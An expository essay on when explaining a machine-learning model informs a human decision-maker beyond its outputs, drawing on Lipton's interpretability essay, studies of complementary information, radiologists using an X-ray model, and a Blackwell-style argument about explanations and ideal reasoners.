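# When explaining a model tells a decision-maker more than its outputs do

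## Using a model to inform a decision instead of making it

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A developer collects many inputs with their true labels, such as CT scans labelled with whether cancer was later found, or the facts of financial transactions labelled with the returns they eventually earned. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts these until the model's results come close to the labels. The trained model can then take an unlabelled scan and return an output, which may be a label, a score or a recommended action.

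In symbols, let $x_i$ be the input of the $i$-th example, $y_i$ its true label and $f(x_i)$ the model's output for it. A loss function $L$ gives the penalty for the distance between output and label. Training searches for a function $f$ that makes the average penalty over all $n$ examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This average is the prediction error. Developers usually compute it, or a related measure such as the share of correct labels, again on examples they held back from training. The formula uses only outputs and labels, so two models that return the same output for every case get the same score, even if one is a short list of rules and the other a neural network with millions of parameters. The formula also leaves out the person who will read the outputs.

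A model can predict labels accurately without having learned the reasons for them. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton gives an example in the 2018 magazine version of his essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, an image classifier trained on some of the photographs may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on the rest.

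How to use the output is a separate choice. One option is to let a decision rule act on it automatically. In a spam filter, for example, the model estimates how likely a message is to be spam, and the program discards every message above some threshold without anyone reading the estimate. For a system like this, prediction error comes fairly close to measuring what the owner wants, at least once the owner has decided how much spam to accept to avoid losing one legitimate message.

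The other option is to give the model's output to a person who makes the decision. A radiologist sees a probability of cancer beside the scan, a judge sees a predicted risk of reoffending before ruling on release, and an analyst sees a forecast return before investing. The decision-maker usually has information that wasn't in the model's input, such as a conversation with the patient. The output is therefore one piece of evidence among several, and its value depends on what the decision-maker can do with it.

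The difference between informing a decision and making it has legal weight in the United States. California's new rules on automated decisions cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the regulator narrowed the definition after commenters objected that the draft could cover spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to avoid the rules. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to change the decision, according to the law firm Manatt's summary in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

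The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more than California does when the users are clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's nonbinding guidance on which programs count as medical devices. Under it, a program that makes recommendations to clinicians stays outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, its maker intends them to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. (Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device, so the CT model above would not qualify.) California's test is whether the reviewer understands the output, while the FDA exemption depends on whether she gets something besides the output. Anything of that sort, from a highlighted patch of a scan to a list of earlier patients, is an explanation. Neither rule establishes whether the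 explanation helps her decide better.

People who build models report that users ask for explanations. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The users of their models included physicians, bank staff handling loan applications and engineers trying to predict failures in critical machinery. One interviewee, whose company's model helps physicians choose procedures for lung cancer patients, said the physicians almost always want an explanation of the prediction. Another, a data scientist in healthcare, had learned that a ranking of 200 factors is little use to a doctor who always looks at the same five, and that physicians care most about the factors they can change.

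Some teams in these interviews built models mainly to understand an outcome rather than predict it. One team modelled surgeons' performance to find out which factors drive it. A social media company modelled which users would come back, and its data scientist told Hong and colleagues that the team wanted to know what correlated with coming back, not to squeeze out the last bit of accuracy. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, found through acquaintances and referrals, and they were often describing other people's needs. Their accounts are good evidence that people want explanations, but they do little to show that this demand is wise.

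### Lipton on informativeness

Interpretability is the usual name for whatever makes a model understandable to people. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers claimed it for their models without agreeing on what it meant, and so first asked why anyone wanted it. Some researchers wanted grounds to trust a model. Others hoped to find hints of cause and effect that scientists could then test. Others worried about models that fail when conditions change. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who gets treatment would have removed the extra care that made its predictions accurate. Later versions of the essay add fairness as a motive. The motive most directly relevant to a decision-maker is what Lipton calls informativeness.

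All of these motives rest on the same inference. The standard scores need only outputs and true labels, so someone who also asks for an interpretation presumably wants something the scores leave out. Lipton rightly hedges this inference, noting that people may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even where the understanding serves no purpose. Developers can also close some of the gaps by writing a better objective, for instance one that counts a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. A lack of informativeness looks harder to fix this way, because how useful a message is depends on what its reader already knows, and a set of labelled scans seldom includes what the radiologist knew.

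Lipton writes that models sometimes assist people instead of acting, a setting he takes from Kim and colleagues (2015) and Huysmans and colleagues (2011). The training objective may be to reduce error, but "the real-world purpose is to provide useful information". In the 2017 revision, he added an analogy in which a doctoral student asks her advisor where to submit a paper, and the advisor only names a conference. Even if the advisor is competent and the answer is right, the student can do little with it, because the name alone gives her no way to combine the advisor's knowledge with her own.

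Suppose, to add to Lipton's example, that the student knows one of her experiments is shaky and the advisor does not. If the advisor picked the conference because its reviewers care mostly about theory, the shaky experiment hardly matters and she should follow the advice. If the advisor picked it because its reviewers love careful experiments, she should submit somewhere else. The advisor names the same conference in both cases, so she needs to hear the reason to work out whether what she knows overturns the advice.

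The analogy is kind to machine learning in one respect. An advisor can state a reason when asked, and can answer a follow-up question. A neural network has parameters, and someone has to devise a method that turns them into anything resembling a reason. (The advisor's stated reason may also be an invention after the fact. Lipton notes that, for all anyone knows, people decide by one process and explain by another.)

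The wording of this passage changed from one publication to the next. In the 2016 text, the model's purpose is to provide "useful evidence", and the passage doesn't compare the outputs with anything further the model might convey. The 2017 revision changes this to "useful information" and adds that outputs are the most obvious way for a model to convey information, but that it may be possible "via some procedure" to convey more. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), published in *ACM Queue* that spring, kept "via some procedure" but dropped the student and her advisor. The October 2018 version in *Communications of the ACM* is more definite about the procedure, expressing the hope of informing the decision-maker further "by probing the patterns that the model has extracted".

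"Some procedure" could mean almost anything, including a search engine attached to the model. The October wording places the extra information inside the model, in the regularities of the training data that it has come to rely on. This is a stronger idea because it implies that training leaves behind something of value that the outputs do not pass on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* presents this only as a hope, with no experiment to support it. At about the same time, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) drew a similar distinction in *Interpretable machine learning* between using a model for prediction and interpreting what it has learned.

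### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the ways of making a model interpretable into transparency, meaning how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers what else people can learn from it.

Lipton applies transparency to the whole model, its parts, and its training algorithm. A person should be able to work through every calculation in the whole model in a reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, if it has 20 parameters, but few could if it has a thousand. Each input and parameter should also have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. As for the training algorithm, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model settles on a single solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

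A decision-maker can inspect a transparent model and still draw a false conclusion from it. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk with a weight for vaccination. The weight can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine. A doctor who takes a positive weight to mean that vaccination raises flu risk would be wrong, even though the model does use that weight.

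Lipton argues that post-hoc explanations can be informative without showing how a model works. His example is a diagnosis model that points the doctor to similar cases. A neural network turns each scan into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. A program can take one of those lists for the new scan, find the training scans with the most similar lists, and display them. The doctor learns almost nothing about how the network computes, but she gets a handful of earlier patients whose images and outcomes she can examine for herself. Similarly, people explain their decisions to one another without showing how their brains reached them. A developer can also keep the most accurate model available, however opaque, and explain it afterwards.

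An explanation that is free to leave out a model's workings can also misrepresent them. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model explains its strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, so its sentences can be plausible without describing what the first model did. He compares this to admissions officers who credit "leadership" for decisions that actually track race or gender. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Faithfulness is worth having, but it differs from informativeness. The vaccination weight is faithful but can mislead, and the earlier patients can help a doctor even though they describe very little of the computation. Lipton argues that anyone who proposes a post-hoc method should say what it is for and provide evidence that it does that.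 In the 2018 versions he adds that research on verbal explanations had so far "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they liked.

Most explanations take one of five forms. Highlighted inputs mark the parts of a case that most affect the output, such as the region of a scan where small changes would change the score most. Similar cases are past examples that the model represents in nearly the same way as the new one. Rules state conditions under which the model returns a given output, such as blood pressure and age both being above certain values. Concepts link the output to a property that people can recognise or learn, such as the ragged edge of a tumour, and that researchers can match to something inside the model. Text explanations give a reason in ordinary sentences, often written by a second model.

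Explanations of the same form can teach a person about the case, the model, or the world. For example, a highlighted patch on a chest scan may draw a radiologist's eye to a nodule she had overlooked, which tells her about the case. If the highlight falls on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, she learns something worrying about the model. If the same unremarkable-looking patch of tissue is highlighted in thousands of patients who later fall ill, she may have a clue about the disease itself.

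Much depends on what Lipton means by "additional information", which he does not define. The information could be additional to the output alone, or to the output together with everything the decision-maker already knows and could have worked out for herself. A method computes the highlighted patch from the same scan and the same model as the output, and the radiologist already has the scan, so in one sense the patch gives her nothing new. Yet the student with the shaky experiment would plainly have gained from hearing her advisor's reason.

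## Why a more accurate model can be less useful to a person

A model can have low prediction error without improving the decisions of the person who uses it. Its outputs may repeat what she already knows, it may predict something that doesn't affect her decision, or she may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

Suppose a person answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 80 right. Model A gets 90 right, and its 10 errors are all among the 20 cases the person gets wrong. Model B gets 85 right, and its 15 errors are all among the 80 cases the person gets right.

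| Cases out of 100 | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 65 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Right if she always follows the model | 90 | 85 |
| Right if she always knows whom to follow | 90 | 100 |

When the decision-maker and model A disagree, A is always right. Her own judgement therefore adds nothing, and she can get 90 of the 100 cases right by always following A. With model B, either she or the model is right in every case, so she would get all 100 right if she always knew which to follow. If she doesn't know, she can always follow B and get 85 right, five fewer than with A.

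She and B disagree on 35 cases. If she settles a share $q$ of them correctly, she gets $65 + 35q$ right, so to beat the 90 she could get with A, she must settle more than 25 of the 35 correctly, or about 71%. Tossing a coin would get half of them right, and always siding with B would get 57%. B is therefore the better assistant only for someone who can tell when B is right to disagree with them. A yes or no from B isn't enough to tell, but a confidence score, an explanation, or something she knows about the patient might be.

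### Measuring what the model adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a way to measure complementary information, meaning information that bears on the decision and that the person's own judgement doesn't already use. They build on the value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff from seeing a signal before acting. Let $D$ be the decisions people make on their own and $V$ a further signal, such as the model's output. Let $R(\cdot)$ be the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees only what is in the brackets and knows how it relates to the truth. The complementary value of $V$ is then

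$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

To estimate this, an analyst needs past cases that record the person's decision, the model's output and the true outcome. The analyst trains one statistical model to predict the outcome from the person's decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the output together. For each case, the analyst works out the best action under each prediction and scores both actions against what happened. The analyst then averages the difference in scores across all cases.

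The method infers what people know from how their decisions vary, so a yes-or-no decision can make someone look less informed than she is. A radiologist may notice a faint shadow and become slightly more worried but still answer no, so her answer doesn't show that she noticed it.

For the two models above, if the errors fall evenly on yes and no cases, the complementary value is 10 extra correct answers for A and only 5 for B. A's higher value is correct here, because even an ideal reasoner who sees only the two answers can do no better than follow B when they disagree. Raising the number of correct answers from 85 to 100 would require some way to identify the cases B gets wrong.

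Guo and colleagues tested the measure on 421 people recruited online, who guessed the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person saw six facts about a house, guessed its price, and later revised the guess after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the facts, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, by renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling the numbers. One model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four facts people could understand. The models' average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the six-fact model had about 1.8 times the complementary value.

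People who saw the six-fact model's predictions cut their error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the other model. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference alone is weak evidence. It grew to 6.94 against 5.31 points when the researchers also showed how much each fact had moved the prediction and highlighted the facts that carried information earlier guessers had missed. Without the highlights, showing each fact's effect did not help users of the six-fact model (5.88 points, against 5.96 with no explanation). The researchers acknowledge that they created the advantage by hiding the meaning of two facts. Their experiment shows that two models can differ in complementary value even when accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but it doesn't show how often real models differ this much.

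On existing chest X-ray data, with blood tests as a proxy for the truth, the measure showed that five image models each added information to radiologists' written reports, and that the reports added information to each model. The results were less encouraging for deepfake detection. A model with about 65% accuracy supplied roughly 65% of the available information value about which videos were fake, while people's unaided answers supplied about 15%. When people saw the model's prediction, their answers supplied only about 30%.

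### What the decision turns on

A model can also predict a label well without helping anyone choose. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a physician deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is $p$, the biopsy is worth $p$ on average, so she should order it whenever $p$ is above $\epsilon$.

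When $\epsilon = 0.3$, a physician should order a biopsy for a patient whose risk is 40%, even though "healthy" is the more likely label and a model that returns it will be right for six in ten such patients. Better probability estimates may not help the physician either. A model that lowers its estimate for healthy patients from 5% to 1% reduces its prediction error but doesn't change any biopsy decision.

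A model that is useless by itself can also be valuable to someone with other evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the case of a very rare disease that doctors treat only when they are confident enough that a patient has it. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease and doctors treat when the probability is above 50%. Suppose also that the model's warning and the doctor's bedside findings each independently multiply the odds of disease by 50. Either one alone raises the probability to about 5%, far too low for treatment, but together they raise it to about 71%.

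Sometimes a model's label is the wrong quantity for the decision. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know which patients would do worse without treatment, but the pneumonia model in Lipton's essay did not predict this.

### Training a model for the team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to write the decision-maker into the training objective. In their set-up, she sees the model's recommendation and its confidence, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs $\beta$. Solving the case takes effort, which costs a further $\lambda$. She is right with probability $a$ whenever she solves a case, and she takes the model's confidence at face value. It pays her to accept only if that confidence is at least

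$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

If she never errs ($a = 1$), a mistake lowers the payoff by 1, and solving the case herself lowers it by 0.5, then the threshold is 75%. Raising the model's confidence in the right answer from 55% to 70% lowers the usual training loss but doesn't help the pair, because she will still solve that case herself.

Bansal and colleagues retrained models to maximise the expected payoff of a person and model working together. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, two on credit risk, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. On one artificial dataset, a linear model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points, while the expected payoff rose by about 0.1, from 0.524. On the hospital data, a linear model's accuracy fell by less than half a point and the payoff rose by 0.066. The retrained models typically did worse on uncertain cases, where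 the person would take over, and made more confident predictions elsewhere.

On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model had low confidence in every case, so all the decisions fell to the person. This was sensible under the assumed payoffs. The most accurate linear model was right 73% of the time and earned 0.487 when paired with a person, while a person who never errs earns 0.5 alone.

These gains are in expected payoff, which the researchers compute from the model's confidence in the true label. They also counted the rewards that the person and model would collect together on test cases, and retraining lowered that total on all four real datasets, for both linear models and neural networks. Part of the reason may be that extra confidence in a correct answer the person would have accepted anyway raises the expected payoff but leaves the reward unchanged. The researchers found a similar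 mismatch when they searched exhaustively for the best linear model on simplified data, so poor optimisation doesn't fully explain it.

The decision-maker in these experiments is also a formula, with the same accuracy on every case, so the experiments leave out how much her errors overlap with the model's, which is the difference between model A and model B. Bansal and colleagues make a good argument that accuracy can be the wrong target, but they don't yet have a training method that reliably optimizes for a better one. More recent work, such as *ComplLLM* (2026), uses complementary information as the objective for training language models to point out evidence in a text that decision-makers have not used.

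### Knowing when to trust the output

A decision-maker who relies on a model's confidence needs that confidence to be lower when the model is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that it often isn't. They put questions on science, long texts, factual claims and deception to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%.

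The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to follow would have reached about 78% accuracy. The researchers' best rule for choosing by confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. The people were not specialists, and experts might have been right more often where the model failed. With a stronger model, there would presumably be fewer questions that people get right and the model gets wrong.

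Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7% alone. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they showed no significant improvement where the model was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors were more similar to the model's when they had assistance. This is a drawback, because a person paired with model B is valuable only while her errors differ from the model's.

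### Radiologists who knew more than the model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professionals who had information that the model lacked. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. The model, CheXpert, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, used only the image and returned a probability for each of several conditions. Radiologists usually also see the patient's history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a shadow on the lung probably means pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without the cough, cancer becomes more likely.

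The radiologists worked under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's history, the image with the model's probabilities, and the image with both. Most of them saw different patients in each condition. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, so that the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the model. Another 35 read each patient first without the model and then with it. The researchers used the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both image and history, as the standard of truth.

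The model ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates towards them and closed about 18% of the gap, yet on average the estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdict. The patient's history did help, cutting the distance from the verdict by 4%. (The specialists had read the same history, which may flatter its effect, although the results held up under several other ways of fixing the truth.)

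The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the model's predictions helped the radiologists when the predicted probability of a condition was very low, and made them less accurate when it was in the middle range. Extra information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, because an ideal reasoner can ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

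To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the changes in their estimates:

$$\text{log-odds with the model} = b \times (\text{evidence from the model}) + d \times (\text{log-odds from her own reading})$$

An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only the evidence from the model that she didn't already have from her own reading. The equation that best fitted the radiologists had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, with the model's evidence entered as if it were independent of their own. They gave the model too little weight, and they also counted some evidence twice, because their readings and the model's output were based on the same image.

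If one patient in five has the condition, and a radiologist and the model both arrive at 60% from the same shadow, she should stay at 60%, because the model's output adds no new information. With the fitted weights, she goes up to about 69%. Counting the same evidence twice can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the output, whereas giving the model too little weight would only have wasted part of its value. The radiologists received probabilities without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have avoided the mistake if they had known which shadow the model was relying on.

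### When automating does better

If the model beats most radiologists and they can't make good use of it, perhaps it should decide alone. A meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite in their work on complementary information gives this view some support. It found that people working with a model do worse on average than the better of the two does alone.

Agarwal and colleagues used the model's probability for each X-ray to calculate whether the model, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the model's output should read it. They focused on one condition, airspace opacity, and priced a radiologist's reading at 10 dollars. If a missed case costs less than about 100 dollars, the model should decide nearly all cases. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should handle up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the output. An ideal reasoner would use the output far more, although the model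 would still decide 21% of cases alone at 10,000 dollars per miss.

Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically for a person who counts shared evidence twice. In their theory, showing her the model's output helps only if what it adds to her knowledge outweighs what she loses by misusing it. If she and the model share little evidence, the output helps her until the model becomes good enough to do better alone. If they share a moderate amount, a weak model makes her decisions worse, a stronger one improves them, and a still stronger one should replace her. If they share most of their evidence, combining them is never the best option. In all three cases, the model alone eventually does best, assuming it keeps improving and she never learns to use it better.

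People may learn to use a model better with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or started checking its findings less carefully. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality, so the software may have helped the hospital without improving anyone's diagnoses.

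Automation looks best when the model, like A, errs on the same cases as the person, the predicted label settles the decision, and new cases resemble the test cases. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting confident outputs without further thought becomes dangerous when conditions shift. Involving a person makes more sense when a miss would have serious consequences and she has information the model cannot obtain, such as the patient's history. But she may still do better without the model's output if she is likely to count the same evidence twice. In the radiology experiment, combining the two could have produced a modest gain. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the model alone scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88.

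## What an explanation can tell someone that the output does not

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues already had the X-rays that the model used. Whether they would have learned anything more from an explanation of the model's output depends on what counts as information.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the source of the biopsy example above, Guo and colleagues judge an explanation as they would any other signal, by how much it could improve someone's decision.

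### The value of a signal

Every decision task has a state, a set of actions and a utility function. The state $s$ is the fact the decision-maker needs but doesn't know, such as whether the patient has the disease. She picks an action $a$, and the utility $u(a,s)$ is what the action is worth if the state is $s$. She may see a signal $V$ before choosing, which can be a scan, an output, an explanation, or several of these together.

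When an ideal reasoner sees the value $v$, she updates the probability of each state by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Her average payoff, written $R$ as before, is

$$R(V) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

Without a signal, she has to take the same action in every case, so her highest expected payoff is $R(\varnothing) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$. The value of information is $R(V) - R(\varnothing)$.

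Guo and colleagues' work on complementary information uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain is a loss of 100, carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The average loss is 30 from leaving the umbrella at home and 35 from taking it, so a person who can't see the sky should leave it. Suppose also that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that rain follows 50% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. If the person takes the umbrella only when it's cloudy, the average loss is 25 on cloudy days and 10 on clear ones, or 17.5 overall. Looking at the sky therefore reduces the average loss by 12.5. If clouds only raised the chance of rain from 28% to 32%, looking wouldn't reduce the loss at all, because the person would leave the umbrella at home either way.

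The value of an explanation $Z$ to someone who already has the information $W$ is $R(W \cup Z) - R(W)$. This definition removes the ambiguity in Lipton's phrase "additional information". If $W$ is the output alone, almost any explanation will add something for some decision. $W$ should instead include the output and everything else the decision-maker knows about the case.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

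Let $X$ be everything the decision-maker can see about the case, including all the model's inputs, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the output. Most explanation methods compute $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, using a model that no longer changes. Guo and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner:

$$R(X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z) = R(X \cup \hat{Y})$$

The proof uses a theorem about comparing sources of evidence, which the statistician David Blackwell presented in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and developed further in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One signal is a garbling of another if someone who has only the second can produce the first from it, perhaps adding random noise, without knowing the state. A blurred copy of an X-ray is a garbling of the X-ray. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal reasoner does at least as well with the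 original as with the garbling, whatever she has to decide, because she can always make the garbling herself and act on that. Conversely, if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other is a garbling of it.

Guo and colleagues apply the theorem in both directions. Someone with the inputs and the output can run the explanation program, so the inputs, output and explanation together are a garbling of the inputs and output alone. The inputs and output are also a garbling of all three, because someone with all three can discard the explanation. Each set is therefore at least as valuable as the other, so their values must be equal.

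The argument needs one condition. Once the inputs and the output are fixed, the explanation must not depend on the state in any further way:

$$p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, s) = p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

Guo and colleagues assume that the same case always gets the same explanation, but the proof doesn't need this. LIME, a popular method, changes the input at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, so the same case can get different explanations. This randomness comes from the computer and is unrelated to the patient's health.

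Looking inside the model doesn't help either. A neural network's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an output, all come from the input, so a summary of them is also a garbling of the input. Similar cases don't tell an ideal reasoner anything new either. The outcomes of earlier patients aren't in the new patient's scan, but a program picks those patients from a fixed library using only that scan, and an ideal reasoner already knows how often scans like it go with disease.

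A corollary makes this result less worrying for people who build explanations. If $X$ contains all the model's inputs, the output is itself a garbling of $X$, so $R(X \cup \hat{Y}) = R(X)$ and the ideal reasoner gains nothing from the model either. But real people do benefit from models, and in the house-price experiment their guesses improved even with the model that used only facts they could understand.

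Proposition 1 is most useful for identifying where the value of explanations can come from. It assumes a reasoner who sees the model's inputs, can extract everything they contain, and knows how they relate to the outcome. An explanation of this kind can only inform someone for whom at least one of these assumptions fails. Guo and colleagues write that offering explanations to people "assumes irrationality", which seems too strong, since a doctor who hasn't seen a lab result may still be reasoning perfectly well.

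### When the doctor does not see the inputs

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same score, a 0.7 probability of illness, 50 because of a lab value and 50 because of a scan. The doctor sees the score but neither the lab values nor the scans. She also knows that the clinic mishandled the blood samples of 20 patients in each group, but the model's inputs don't include this information.

A mishandled sample makes a lab value unreliable. Among the patients flagged for a lab value, 15% of those with mishandled samples are ill (3 of 20), compared with 90% of those with sound samples (27 of 30). Among those flagged for a scan, 80% are ill (40 of 50), whether or not the blood sample was mishandled. In total, 70 of the 100 patients are ill, which matches the score. The doctor knows these rates, and a decision is correct if the doctor treats an ill patient or doesn't treat a well one.

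| What the doctor has | Her best policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Treat everyone | 70 |
| Score and reason | Treat everyone | 70 |
| Score and knowledge of the samples | Spare the 40 with mishandled samples | 72 |
| Score, reason and knowledge of the samples | Spare the 20 with mishandled samples and a lab-based score | 84 |

The reason alone doesn't help, since most patients in both groups are ill (60% and 80%). Knowing which samples were mishandled helps a little, because 19 of those 40 patients are ill, so treating none of them gives 21 correct decisions and treating all of them gives 19. If she also has the reason, she can tell which 20 of the 40 scores the mishandling spoiled, and she makes 12 more correct decisions than she would from knowing about the samples alone.

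Amin and colleagues give the general condition for this pattern. A signal is worth more to someone who already has another signal if the two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Here, the reason alone adds 0 to the value of the score, the doctor's knowledge alone adds 2, and the two together add 14. If researchers tested these explanations on volunteers who knew nothing about the samples, they would correctly find no benefit, but would be wrong to conclude that doctors wouldn't benefit.

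The pattern also depends on the decision. Suppose that treating an ill patient is worth 1, treating a well one is worth 0, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.7. The doctor should then treat only when the probability of illness is above 70%. The reason alone is now worth 5 points over the 100 patients, because she can leave the lab group, where only 60% are ill, untreated. But it adds only 2 points once she knows which samples are unreliable, because that already lets her leave many of the same patients untreated. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals "complements" only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, so the reason and the doctor's knowledge do not qualify.

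The value of the explanation in this example also depends on how faithful it is. If the explanation program names the wrong reason for one patient in five, at random, the doctor's best policy stays the same but gives about 79 correct decisions instead of 84. The value of the reason falls from 12 to about 7.

Proposition 1 still holds here. A doctor who looked up every lab value and scan and knew how the model weighs them could work out the reason for its output herself, so a program that told her the reason would add nothing. But opening 100 records takes time, and there may be no one who can know how the model weighs what they contain.

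### When the inputs are too hard to read

Someone can also have all the inputs and still learn little from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information doesn't account for this difficulty. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but an analyst who can't break it learns next to nothing.

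Xu and colleagues define usable information by limiting the rules the observer can apply. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of prediction rules within her powers. Each rule $f$ takes an observation $x$ and gives a probability to every possible state. Her remaining uncertainty is the smallest average penalty that any of these rules can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(S \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](s)\big]$$

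The penalty is small if the rule gave a high probability to the true state. The usable information in $X$ about the state is the drop in this uncertainty from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(X \to S) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(S \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information. The value of information for an ideal reasoner with the same logarithmic loss also equals Shannon's mutual information.

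Suppose a patient is ill exactly when she has one of two findings but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. A doctor knows whether each finding is present, but can only add up points for them and turn the total into a probability. No choice of points beats answering 50% for every patient, so the findings give the doctor no usable information. If an explanation tells the doctor that the patient has exactly one finding, the doctor knows she is ill, which an ideal reasoner could have worked out from the findings alone.

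In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality says that processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about something else. This inequality, which is closely related to the garbling argument, doesn't hold for usable information. Decrypting a message makes much more of its information usable to anyone without unlimited computation. An explanation program can similarly help a person use information in a scan she can't fully read.

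To isolate what an explanation adds, one can compare the person's remaining uncertainty before and after she sees it, given what she already had. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional measure of this kind, for the information in one variable that is usable beyond another. With $W$ for the inputs and the output together, the amount is

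$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(S \mid W) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(S \mid W, Z)$$

This can be positive where Proposition 1 gives zero.

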